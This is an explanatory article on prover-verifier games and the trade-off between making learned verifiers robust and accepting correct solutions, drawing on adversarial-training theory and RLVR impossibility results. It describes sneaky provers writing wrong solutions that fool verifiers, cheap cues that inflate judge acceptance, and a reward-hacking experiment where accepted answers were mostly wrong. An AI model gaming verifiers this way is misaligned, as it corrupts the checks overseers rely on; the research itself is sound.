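# The Trade-off Between Verifier Robustness and Acceptance of Correct Solutions

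## Provers, verifiers and the two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. The solution usually comes from a language model, which researchers call the prover. Many verifiers are plain software, such as a script that compares the prover's final number with an answer key or runs the prover's code against a set of tests. But an essay or a medical explanation has no answer key, and even in mathematics a key covers only the final number, not the steps. Developers therefore also use language models as verifiers, either by training one for the job or by prompting an existing one.

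A learned verifier can score any text, but it accepts some incorrect solutions and rejects some correct ones. Hardening is any change meant to make the verifier accept fewer incorrect solutions, especially those written to fool it. Researchers disagree about whether hardening must also make the verifier reject more correct solutions.

A learned verifier is a function that takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns a number. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) covers two common types: reward models, which return a continuous score, and prompted judges, which typically return 0 or 1. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early learned verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They briefly trained a language model on GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions from it for each training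 problem, and labelled each solution by its final answer. They then trained a separate model on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. A known flaw was that the labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) argue that whether accepting such a solution is an error depends on whether the developer wants valid reasoning or only right answers.

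### Where the verdicts go

The simplest way to use a verdict is to sample solutions until the verifier accepts one. Cobbe and colleagues instead sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one their verifier scored highest, which raised performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Performance improved with more samples up to about 400, then fell. They suggested that a wider search also finds more solutions that fool the verifier.

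Choosing among candidates is very sensitive to wrong verdicts. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K problems. With a perfect verifier, the chosen answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 21% for a single answer. Accuracy fell to 53% with 10% of verdicts flipped and to 29% with 30% flipped, which is below the 46% that a majority vote achieved with no verifier. Even a low error rate can cause a large drop when wrong candidates far outnumber correct ones. If only two of the 32 answers are correct, a verifier that errs 10% of the time accepts on average 1.8 of those two and three of the 30 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is wrong more often than right.

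Developers also use verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model's weights to favor outputs that score highly. Gupta and Joshi point out that this training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes, so a wrong verdict affects more than the answer being judged.

### The prover–verifier game

One response to that problem is to train the prover and the verifier against each other. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted the interactive proof from complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover interacts with a weaker verifier that can check its claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses that the classical verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Anil and colleagues replaced it with a neural network.

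The game uses yes-or-no questions. The prover sends a message about the question, and the verifier answers it. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Both therefore gain from a "yes" when that is the true answer, but when the true answer is "no", the prover gains only if the verifier is wrong.

In one of their two toy tasks, a small image contains a red or blue plus sign, and the verifier must identify its colour while seeing only part of the image. After training, the prover sent the verifier coordinates. If the plus was the colour that called for a yes, the verifier found it there. If it was the other colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch available, and the verifier rejected the claim.

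High training accuracy in a prover-verifier game is weak evidence that the verifier has learned to check claims, since it may only have picked up a giveaway in the prover's messages. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, and separately the messages themselves, to make the verifier accept. The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The first verifier could have near-zero rates of both errors because these toy tasks have a perfect check, which is not guaranteed to exist for maths solutions written in ordinary English.

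The order of play turned out to matter. If the prover commits to a strategy first, its best option is to send messages that carry no information, and the game need not produce any usable check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, therefore had the verifier move first when they brought the game to language models and grade-school maths (they also proved a theorem about where ideal players would end up). They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that a weaker model or a hurried person can check. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's plain-language account. The researchers gave half of the training problems to the verifier and half to the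 prover, so that the two never trained on the same problem. Each round then ran like this:

1. The prover writes solutions to the verifier's problems, and a program marks each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. The researchers balanced the mixture so that half were correct. In the first round all of them come from the prover as it stood before the game.
2. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem. Training pushes the score V of the correct solution above that of the incorrect one by maximising log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A small penalty keeps scores centred near zero.
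3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on its own problems, and each prompt assigns it one of two roles with equal probability. As the helpful prover it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and as the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. A solution that scores above its batch's average earns that margin if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Anything else gets −1.
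4. The new prover's solutions join the mixture for the next verifier. Both models go back to their starting weights, so only the mixture carries over.

A trick that worked in one round thus appears in the next round's training data labelled "incorrect", so the sneaky prover has to find another. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By round 3, its arithmetic was correct but it misread the problem, making Shawna five times as old as Aliya and her father 75. The rounds stop when the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

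Kirchner and colleagues found that their verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds of training. But these verifiers only rank solutions. Training doesn't set a score above which they accept a solution, so the share of correct solutions they reject is undefined until someone chooses that threshold.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. This is a drop in the prover's own accuracy, though it is easy to confuse with a verifier's wrongful rejections. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed nearly all of the loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution into a checkable form while keeping the answer. Their pair scored 56.9% on a grade-school test, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for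 a prover under the older scheme. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### Counting the errors

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts an incorrect solution and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. Machine-learning papers mostly call these "false positives" and "false negatives". The false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, so the two rates have different denominators.

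Soundness and completeness are the ideals behind these rates, but they are not symmetrical. A verifier is sound if it rejects incorrect solutions from any prover, including one that only searches for incorrect solutions the verifier will accept. A low false-acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes is a much weaker guarantee. A verifier is complete if the prover can supply correct solutions that the verifier accepts, even if it rejects other correct solutions. A verifier that accepts only proofs in one rigid layout can therefore be both sound and complete, yet reject most of the correct work that people and other models produce. Definitions also vary between papers. Kirchner and colleagues additionally require the helpful prover always to be correct. Kim and Lee drop this requirement because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the rest.

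Suppose three verifiers each judge the same 1,000 solutions, of which 600 are correct and 400 incorrect.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 600) | 552 | 480 | 552 |
| Correct solutions rejected (of 600) | 48 | 120 | 48 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted (of 400) | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| False-rejection rate | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| False-acceptance rate | 30% | 15% | 15% |
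| Youden's J | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Let A be the original verifier, and B and C two hardened versions of it. B and C each halve A's false acceptance rate, but B rejects 120 correct solutions, while C rejects 48, no more than A does. Anyone who reports only false acceptances will call B and C equally robust and miss this difference.

The bottom row gives J, a summary statistic from medical testing that equals 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often scores 0. In reinforcement learning, J is the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect solutions when verdicts serve as rewards of 1 and 0. With A as the verifier, a correct solution receives 0.92 on average and an incorrect one 0.30, so the prover learns from a difference of 0.62. Gupta and Joshi state the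 general result that errors scale the learning signal by J when they depend only on whether the solution is correct.

J does not show whether a verifier errs more by accepting incorrect solutions or by rejecting correct ones. Among the verifiers in the same survey, a language model judging competition maths accepted 33.6% of incorrect solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, on different data, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. Their J values are similar, but a developer would notice very different problems.

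### Sliding along the curve, or improving it

A verifier that returns a score accepts solutions that score above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, it accepts fewer incorrect solutions but also fewer correct ones. Its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of incorrect solutions accepted as the threshold changes. A better verifier has a higher curve.

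Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given question this curve and the prover's accuracy fully determine how often a system ends up with a correct answer, whether it resamples until the verifier accepts or takes the best of several solutions. Let π be the share of the prover's solutions that are correct, T the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and F the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. With resampling, the system needs 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)) attempts on average, and the solution it accepts is correct with probability Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)). If the 1,000 solutions above were all answers to one question, A would average 1.49 attempts and be right 82% of the time, B 1.85 attempts and 89%, and C 1.63 attempts and 90%. In this use, the main drawback of B's extra rejections is the added computing time.

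Now suppose someone raises A's threshold until it accepts only 15% of the incorrect solutions, and it then accepts 80% of the correct ones. A now has the same error rates as B. Only the cut-off has changed, not the scores, so A is no better at separating correct from incorrect solutions than before, and B lies on A's ROC curve. No threshold gives A the error rates of C, which accepts 92% of correct solutions at the same 15% false acceptance rate. C therefore has a better ROC curve and separates correct from incorrect solutions more cleanly.

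Hardening may do either of these things, or some of both, and a rise in J doesn't show which. J rises to 0.77 from A to C, but it also rises to 0.65 from A to B, because the stricter threshold removes 15 points of false acceptance and adds only 12 points of false rejection. Any threshold change that lowers one error rate by more than it raises the other will raise J. A higher J after hardening may therefore mean only that the old verifier had a poorly placed threshold. Checking this requires comparing whole curves, or at least finding how many correct solutions the old verifier would have accepted at the new one's false-acceptance rate. Even a match at one threshold doesn't show that the verifiers are equivalent, since Dorner and colleagues showed that two verifiers can perform identically at lenient thresholds and diverge widely at strict ones.

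Two methods of checking solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, had very different trade-off curves in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One method collects 16 judgments of a whole solution and counts the votes to reject. The other proposes specific errors, collects 16 votes on whether each is a substantial error, and uses the highest number of yes votes that any one of them received. Both got their thresholds from the same 100 valid solutions, with the aim of rejecting at most 5% of valid work. The whole-solution vote could meet that target only by rejecting nothing, because at least two of the 100 had drawn 16 votes out of 16 to reject, so it accepted all 58 invalid solutions in the test. The error-by-error method rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

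Opinions differ on how often hardening produces a C rather than only a B, and on how much that matters. Some hold that hardening must increase false rejections, because the signs of a subtle error also appear in unusual correct solutions, and a verifier that gives those signs more weight will reject more of both. Image classifiers, similarly, often lose accuracy on ordinary pictures after training against adversarial ones. Others attribute the extra false rejections to weak models, poor training data or a badly placed threshold, and hold that a better verifier can lower both error rates at once. A third view is that hardening does increase false rejections but is still worthwhile, because they do less damage than false acceptances. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that in arithmetic training runs, systematic false rejections mostly delayed a model's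 learning, while systematic false acceptances could stall it or wreck it.

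## The case that robustness must cost correct solutions

The best-developed argument that hardening must raise false rejections comes from research on image classifiers. For more than a decade, researchers have known that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture with high confidence. Adversarial training, the most successful defence, searches for the worst such change to each training picture and trains the classifier on the altered version. Models trained this way resist attack better but usually do worse on unaltered pictures. Papers therefore report both standard (or clean) accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after an attacker alters them within a fixed limit.

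Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this loss can come from the task rather than the training method. Adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy when they had few training examples, because the altered images served as extra data. With the full training set, it lowered standard accuracy, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further. To explain the pattern, they designed an artificial task simple enough for a proof.

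### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers from which a classifier must predict y. The first number, the strong feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

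A single weak feature barely predicts the label. But averaging d of them shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d, so if η is 3/√d, the average falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is only 0.03. If p is 0.95, a classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift every number by up to 2η, or 0.06 in this example, can move the centre of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then points to the wrong label as reliably as it pointed to the right one before, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. The strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1, hardly moves.

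Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) has at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95% standard accuracy, and a classifier reaches the latter by using the strong feature alone. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the highest achievable robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

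The bound holds because some attacked examples look exactly like some unaltered ones. Take an example with label +1 and a truthful strong feature, and let the attacker flip its weak features. It now has a strong feature of +1 and weak features centred on −η. An unaltered example with label −1 and a misleading strong feature has features with the same distribution, so any guess a classifier makes from them is right for one example and wrong for the other. Examples with a misleading strong feature make up only 1 − p of the unaltered data. A classifier with total error δ can therefore be wrong on at most a share δ/(1 − p) of them, so it gets at most that share of the matching attacked examples right. Those make up a share p of all attacked examples, which gives an accuracy under attack of δp/(1 − p). Making the errors on other unaltered examples instead would only lower that accuracy.

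More data cannot help, because the matching examples are identical. But the training method determines which side of the trade-off a model ends up on. Tsipras and colleagues showed that ordinary training of a linear classifier on this task gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

### The same argument for a verifier

For a verifier, the label is whether a solution is correct. The weak features are traits such as tidy layout, a familiar method and textbook phrasing, each slightly more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. A verifier trained on ordinary solutions will learn to add up these features. Suppose the strong feature is the verifier's own check of whether the steps follow, and this check is right 95% of the time. A sneaky prover can easily lay out a wrong solution neatly, but it has much more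 trouble getting invalid steps past the check.

Existing verifiers respond to cues that a prover can add with no effort. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or generic opening phrases raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for the judge Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. All four models date from 2024. Larger judges were not reliably more resistant.

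Of the same 600 correct and 400 incorrect solutions, the 95% check wrongly fails 30 correct ones and wrongly passes 20 incorrect ones. If the verifier also weighs appearance and accepts 24 of those 30 because they look right, it rejects only 6 correct solutions, or 1%. Now a sneaky prover polishes all 400 incorrect solutions to look right. Of these, 380 fail the check but look right, as do the 30 correct solutions that the check got wrong. The verifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so it also accepts four-fifths of the 380, or 304. With the 20 that pass the check, it accepts 324 of the 400 polished mistakes and rejects 19%, the same figure as in the theorem. To reject all 380, it must also reject all 30, which lowers false acceptances of polished mistakes from 81% to 5% but raises false rejections from 1% to 5%.

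The attacker in the original task alters examples with either label, whereas a sneaky prover disguises only incorrect solutions. The bound still holds for a sneaky prover, as the count above shows, but the hardened verifier can keep using appearance to reject solutions that pass the check and look wrong, which few correct solutions do. It can no longer accept a solution just because it looks right if the solution fails the check. The extra false rejections are therefore of correct solutions that fail the check.

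*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies classes whose examples follow bell curves. When two classes are equally common, it finds no trade-off, since one classifier minimises both standard and robust error. When one class is more common, no classifier minimises both, whatever the training method, computing power or amount of data. The equal case is less reassuring for developers when the attack is one-sided, because it relies on the attacker pushing both classes towards the boundary by the same distance, which leaves the best boundary in the middle.

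A sneaky prover raises only the scores of incorrect solutions, but the verifier may reject more correct ones as a result. Suppose a verifier's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 2 for correct solutions and −2 for incorrect ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. The threshold with the fewest total errors is 0, where both error rates are 2.3%. If the prover can add 1 to the score of any incorrect solution, false acceptances at that threshold rise to 15.9%. The best threshold is now 0.5, where both rates are 6.7%. Raising the threshold moves the verifier along its ROC curve and nearly triples false rejections, although the scores of correct solutions haven't changed.

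### What robustness costs in image classification

The size of this effect in practice is easiest to measure with images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write a classifier's robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered examples the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. For a verifier, boundary error would be the share of verdicts that are right but that a rewrite could overturn.

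Reducing one of the two parts can greatly increase the other. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which points lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always reach the neighbouring strip, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "positive" is more robust, with natural and robust errors of 50% each.

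Their training method, TRADES, minimises the ordinary loss on unaltered examples plus a second term that measures how much the model's output can change when an attacker alters the example. The developer chooses the second term's weight, 1/λ. With a weight near zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. As the weight grows, the model's output varies less around each example, and in the strip example the model ends up as the classifier that always answers "positive".

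Zhang and colleagues tried a range of weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points, from 26.5% to 44.7%, and lowered standard accuracy by about four, from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it again to 5 increased robust accuracy by only about six more points, to 50.6%, and lowered standard accuracy by another five, to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, standard accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

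Results on CIFAR-10 have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same suite of attacks against every entry, lists the original TRADES model at 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy. The top model on the leaderboard reaches 93.7% and 73.7%. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The gap of about one point in clean accuracy understates the loss from robustness, because the robust model is larger and trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

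*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made the comparison fairer by pairing RobustBench's 186 models with ordinary ones, matched by architecture where possible. The table shows how much clean accuracy the robust models with an exact match lost on average in Bunzel's comparison, along with the accuracy of the most robust model on each dataset. The top model's figures come from RobustBench for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from Bunzel for ImageNet, which has 1,000.

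| Dataset | Top model, clean accuracy | Top model, robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

No robust model in Bunzel's comparison beat its matched ordinary network by more than 0.4 points of accuracy. His averages overstate what the best current method would lose, because they include many early models and nothing newer than 2024. They also use accuracies that other researchers published for models trained with different recipes. Even so, years of work on a precisely defined problem have reduced the accuracy lost by making models robust without eliminating that loss, and the top models still lose 17 to 33 points under attack.

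### Where the analogy strains

In all this work, the limit on the attacker keeps the attacker away from the strong feature and ensures that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Neither effect carries over to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a small distance between images served as a stand-in for "looks the same", whereas researchers who attack language models almost always leave the search unbounded.

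A sneaky prover likewise writes its whole solution from scratch, so it can search for wrong solutions that pass the verifier's check. If it finds them, the strong feature fails too. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the sneaky prover moved from false arithmetic to correct arithmetic on a misread problem, which would pass a check of the arithmetic alone. A verifier of text may therefore do worse against a determined prover than the 95% in the theorem.

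The other difficulty is that rewriting a solution can change whether it is correct. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a more general result than the one for the artificial task. Robustness reduces accuracy if every nearly optimal predictor is sharp, meaning that a small change in its input can change its output a lot. Correctness is very sharp, since changing 45 to 46 in one line of arithmetic can make a correct solution incorrect.

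Taken literally, this would count against every good verifier, because a good verifier should change its verdict after that edit and keep it after a change of layout. Bahmani's definition of adversarial error holds the true label fixed while the attacker alters the input, but here the edit changes the label too. Anyone who applies adversarial training to written solutions therefore needs a new label for each rewritten text, and a program can supply one easily only where there is an answer key or a set of tests. Bahmani also warns against generalising from models chosen because they are easy to analyse.

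A third difference is the source of the 5%. In the artificial task, identical inputs can have different labels, so even an ideal classifier must get some wrong. For a fully written solution to a stated maths problem, the text determines whether it is correct. The 5% then reflects how well a particular verifier can check, and a better one might have a smaller figure. Tsipras and colleagues made a similar point about images, writing that even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may get part of their accuracy from fragile features and will lose that part when training removes those features. So the analogy gives good reason to expect that a verifier of limited ability will accept fewer correct solutions as it becomes more robust, but much less reason to expect this of every possible verifier.

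### Limits proved for verifiers themselves

Two recent results do not depend on images. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier as a learner that judges solutions one at a time and finds out after each verdict whether it was right. The solutions can come in any order, and a prover may choose them in response to earlier verdicts. The verifier has a list of candidate rules for what counts as a valid step, one of which is right.

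A simple example shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 kinds of step is invalid, but the verifier isn't told which. If it must never accept an invalid step, it has to reject each kind the first time it appears, which can mean 999 false rejections. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until it learns that a step was invalid, which identifies the invalid kind. Balcan and colleagues proved that allowing a single extra false acceptance can remove an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. They also defined a measure that gives the best achievable trade-off exactly for any list of candidate rules. In its harder settings, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly relaxes the requirement that a verifier accept all the reasoning a trusted expert would accept.

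These false rejections happen while the verifier is learning, and they can end. The cautious verifier in the example makes at most 999 in total, whereas the classifier in the image model keeps making errors however much data it sees. The theory also assumes that the right rule is on the list. A developer who hardens a verifier against a prover that keeps inventing new kinds of step may still spend a long time in the phase where the verifier rejects correct solutions.

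In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a different kind of limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check's verdicts serve as the reward. They assume that the verifier stays fixed during training and makes no false rejections, so it accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Training raises the probability of acceptance without distinguishing between a model that is right more often and one that produces more errors the verifier accepts.

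They then ask what someone could learn from the complete training record, meaning every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Their three impossibility results build on one another:

- Proposition 4.1 concerns detection. An alarm that uses only the record will go off exactly as often when some accepted responses are wrong as when all of them are right.
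- Proposition 4.2 concerns identification. Even someone who knows that accepted errors exist cannot guarantee a correct label for any given accepted response. For every method of labelling, there is a possible truth under which it errs on that response at least half the time.
- Proposition 4.3 concerns control. No correction to training that relies only on the record can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer while correct responses become no rarer.

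The proof compares two cases that differ only in which response is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts only two responses to a prompt, A and B. In the first case A is correct and B is wrong, and in the second the reverse is true. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the rewards, the gradients and the rest of the record are too, and any correction based on the record changes the model in the same way. But the correction must make B rarer without making A rarer in the first case and do the opposite in the second, which no single change can do.

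The general proof does this for all accepted responses at once. Write R for the verdict (1 for accept) and c₁ for one assignment of correctness that fits the verdicts, and define a second assignment c₂ = R − c₁. Rejected responses are incorrect under both, and every accepted response switches label. Random choices in training or monitoring don't help, because both assignments are fixed in advance and the random choices carry no information about which one holds. Penalties that keep the model close to its starting point don't help either, because they limit how far the probability of accepted errors can move but not in which direction.

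In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but ended with the correct two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Proposition 4.3 concerns correct responses that the prover stops writing, which are not false rejections, but the same swap of labels applies to hardening. Suppose a developer uses only a verifier's past verdicts to make it stricter, so that it now rejects some responses it used to accept. Those responses are errors under one assignment of labels and correct under the other. The verdicts cannot rule out the second case, in which the stricter verifier rejects correct responses.

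Two of the assumptions behind this result restrict it little. Allowing the verifier to make false rejections would only make a guarantee harder to give, because more assignments of correctness would be possible. Moya and colleagues also model training as smooth, noise-free gradient ascent, but the matching records don't depend on that. The more important restriction is that the guarantee must hold under every assignment of correctness that fits the verdicts, even an absurd one in which valid arithmetic is wrong and copied hints are right. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed in a particular case, and that the obstacle can be removed by knowledge linking a response's content to its correctness, or by audits that reveal whether some accepted responses are truly correct.

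Most hardening methods bring in outside knowledge of which solutions are correct. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, each new verifier trains on solutions that a program has checked against known answers, so the proof does not cover it. The proof does cover a developer who has no answer key, trusted reviewer or other check besides the verifier being hardened.

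## The case that the cost can be avoided

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues works because an attacker can make examples with opposite labels identical. Researchers who think robustness need not reduce accuracy reply that real classes rarely overlap in this way. They blame the loss of accuracy on training methods and a lack of training data.

### Room between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in four standard image datasets. For each training image, they found the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. They excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

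| Dataset | Usual limit on the attacker | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are more than 2r apart, where r is the farthest an attacker can move a picture. One such classifier picks the class nearest to the picture. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2r from every other. After an attack, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier labels it correctly both before and after the attack. Even in SVHN, where the classes come closest, the distance between them is 3r.

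The artificial task has no such gap, because its bell curves extend without limit and the two classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but training still has to find it. Their ideal classifier needs to know every picture that could belong to each class, which nobody does. They also measured distances between collected pictures, and they accept that the classes might lie closer together among all possible pictures.

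Yang and colleagues traced the failure of training to poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, while an ordinary network fell only from 100% to 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard remedy for memorisation that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES model's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still did better on unaltered pictures, at 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the accuracy of a TRADES model with the same setting by less than a point on unaltered pictures.

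### Too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that robust training can generalise badly even when a perfect predictor exists and every altered example has the correct label.

Their illustration is a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. Given only a few points, ordinary fitting draws a straight line that stays close to the staircase everywhere. Robust training adds copies of each point, moved slightly to the left and right but kept at the same height, because each step is flat. The curve must now be flat around every training point. The smoothest curve that meets this requirement bends sharply between points and ends up far from the staircase where points are scarce. The added points are all correct, but with so few original points they make the fit worse. Training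 on points along the whole staircase would remove the problem.

Unlabelled examples can replace many of the missing points. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already argued this for the staircase, where the straight line needs only a few labels to be nearly right everywhere, so it can supply the remaining labels itself. In robust self-training, researchers train an ordinary model on the labelled data, use it to label a large unlabelled set, and then train a robust model on both sets. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model has no more ordinary error than the model that supplied the labels, and that its error under attack is equally low.

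On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised these to 91.8% and 58.5%. An ordinary network had 95.2% standard accuracy, so the extra pictures cut the loss in standard accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. The loss is 4.6 points when the comparison is with an ordinary network trained on the same extra pictures, which reached 96.4%.

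Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled data, which suggested to them that it would vanish with infinite data. The top model on RobustBench, with its 300 million synthetic images and its loss of about a point, fits that trend but doesn't prove that the gap would vanish. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

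More data does not always remove the trade-off, however. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a concurrent proof by Min and colleagues in which the outcome depends on the attacker's strength. Against a weak attacker, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. If the attacker can change an example enough to alter its true answer, the trade-off remains even with infinite data.

### Why a perfect judge faces no conflict

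A judge that checked every step of a solution without error would accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one, including a sneaky prover's, so it would never have to choose between the two kinds of error. It could do this even though a correct solution and an incorrect one may differ by a single digit. Image classifiers need a gap between classes only because their attacker alters a picture without altering its label, whereas a sneaky prover's solution really is incorrect.

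The data argument applies more directly to verifiers. A verifier trained on few solutions may learn something false about correct ones when hardening forces it to fit a few disguised mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to their training set so that a shortage of data would not limit the game. Self-training is harder to apply. It works on pictures because an ordinary model labels about 95% of them correctly. A verifier that labels disguised mistakes itself will mark many of them "correct" and then learn from its own errors, so the additional labels must come from another source, such as an answer key.

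Kirchner and colleagues' theorem describes the ideal case. The verifier gives each solution a score from 0 to 1, and its loss is zero only if the correct solutions it receives score 1 and the incorrect ones score 0. The prover always gets a higher reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score earns a higher reward. The verifier commits to its scoring first, and the prover then makes its best response. The players are in a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if neither can gain by changing its strategy. The theorem states that they are in such an equilibrium exactly when the verifier is sound and is complete with the helpful prover.

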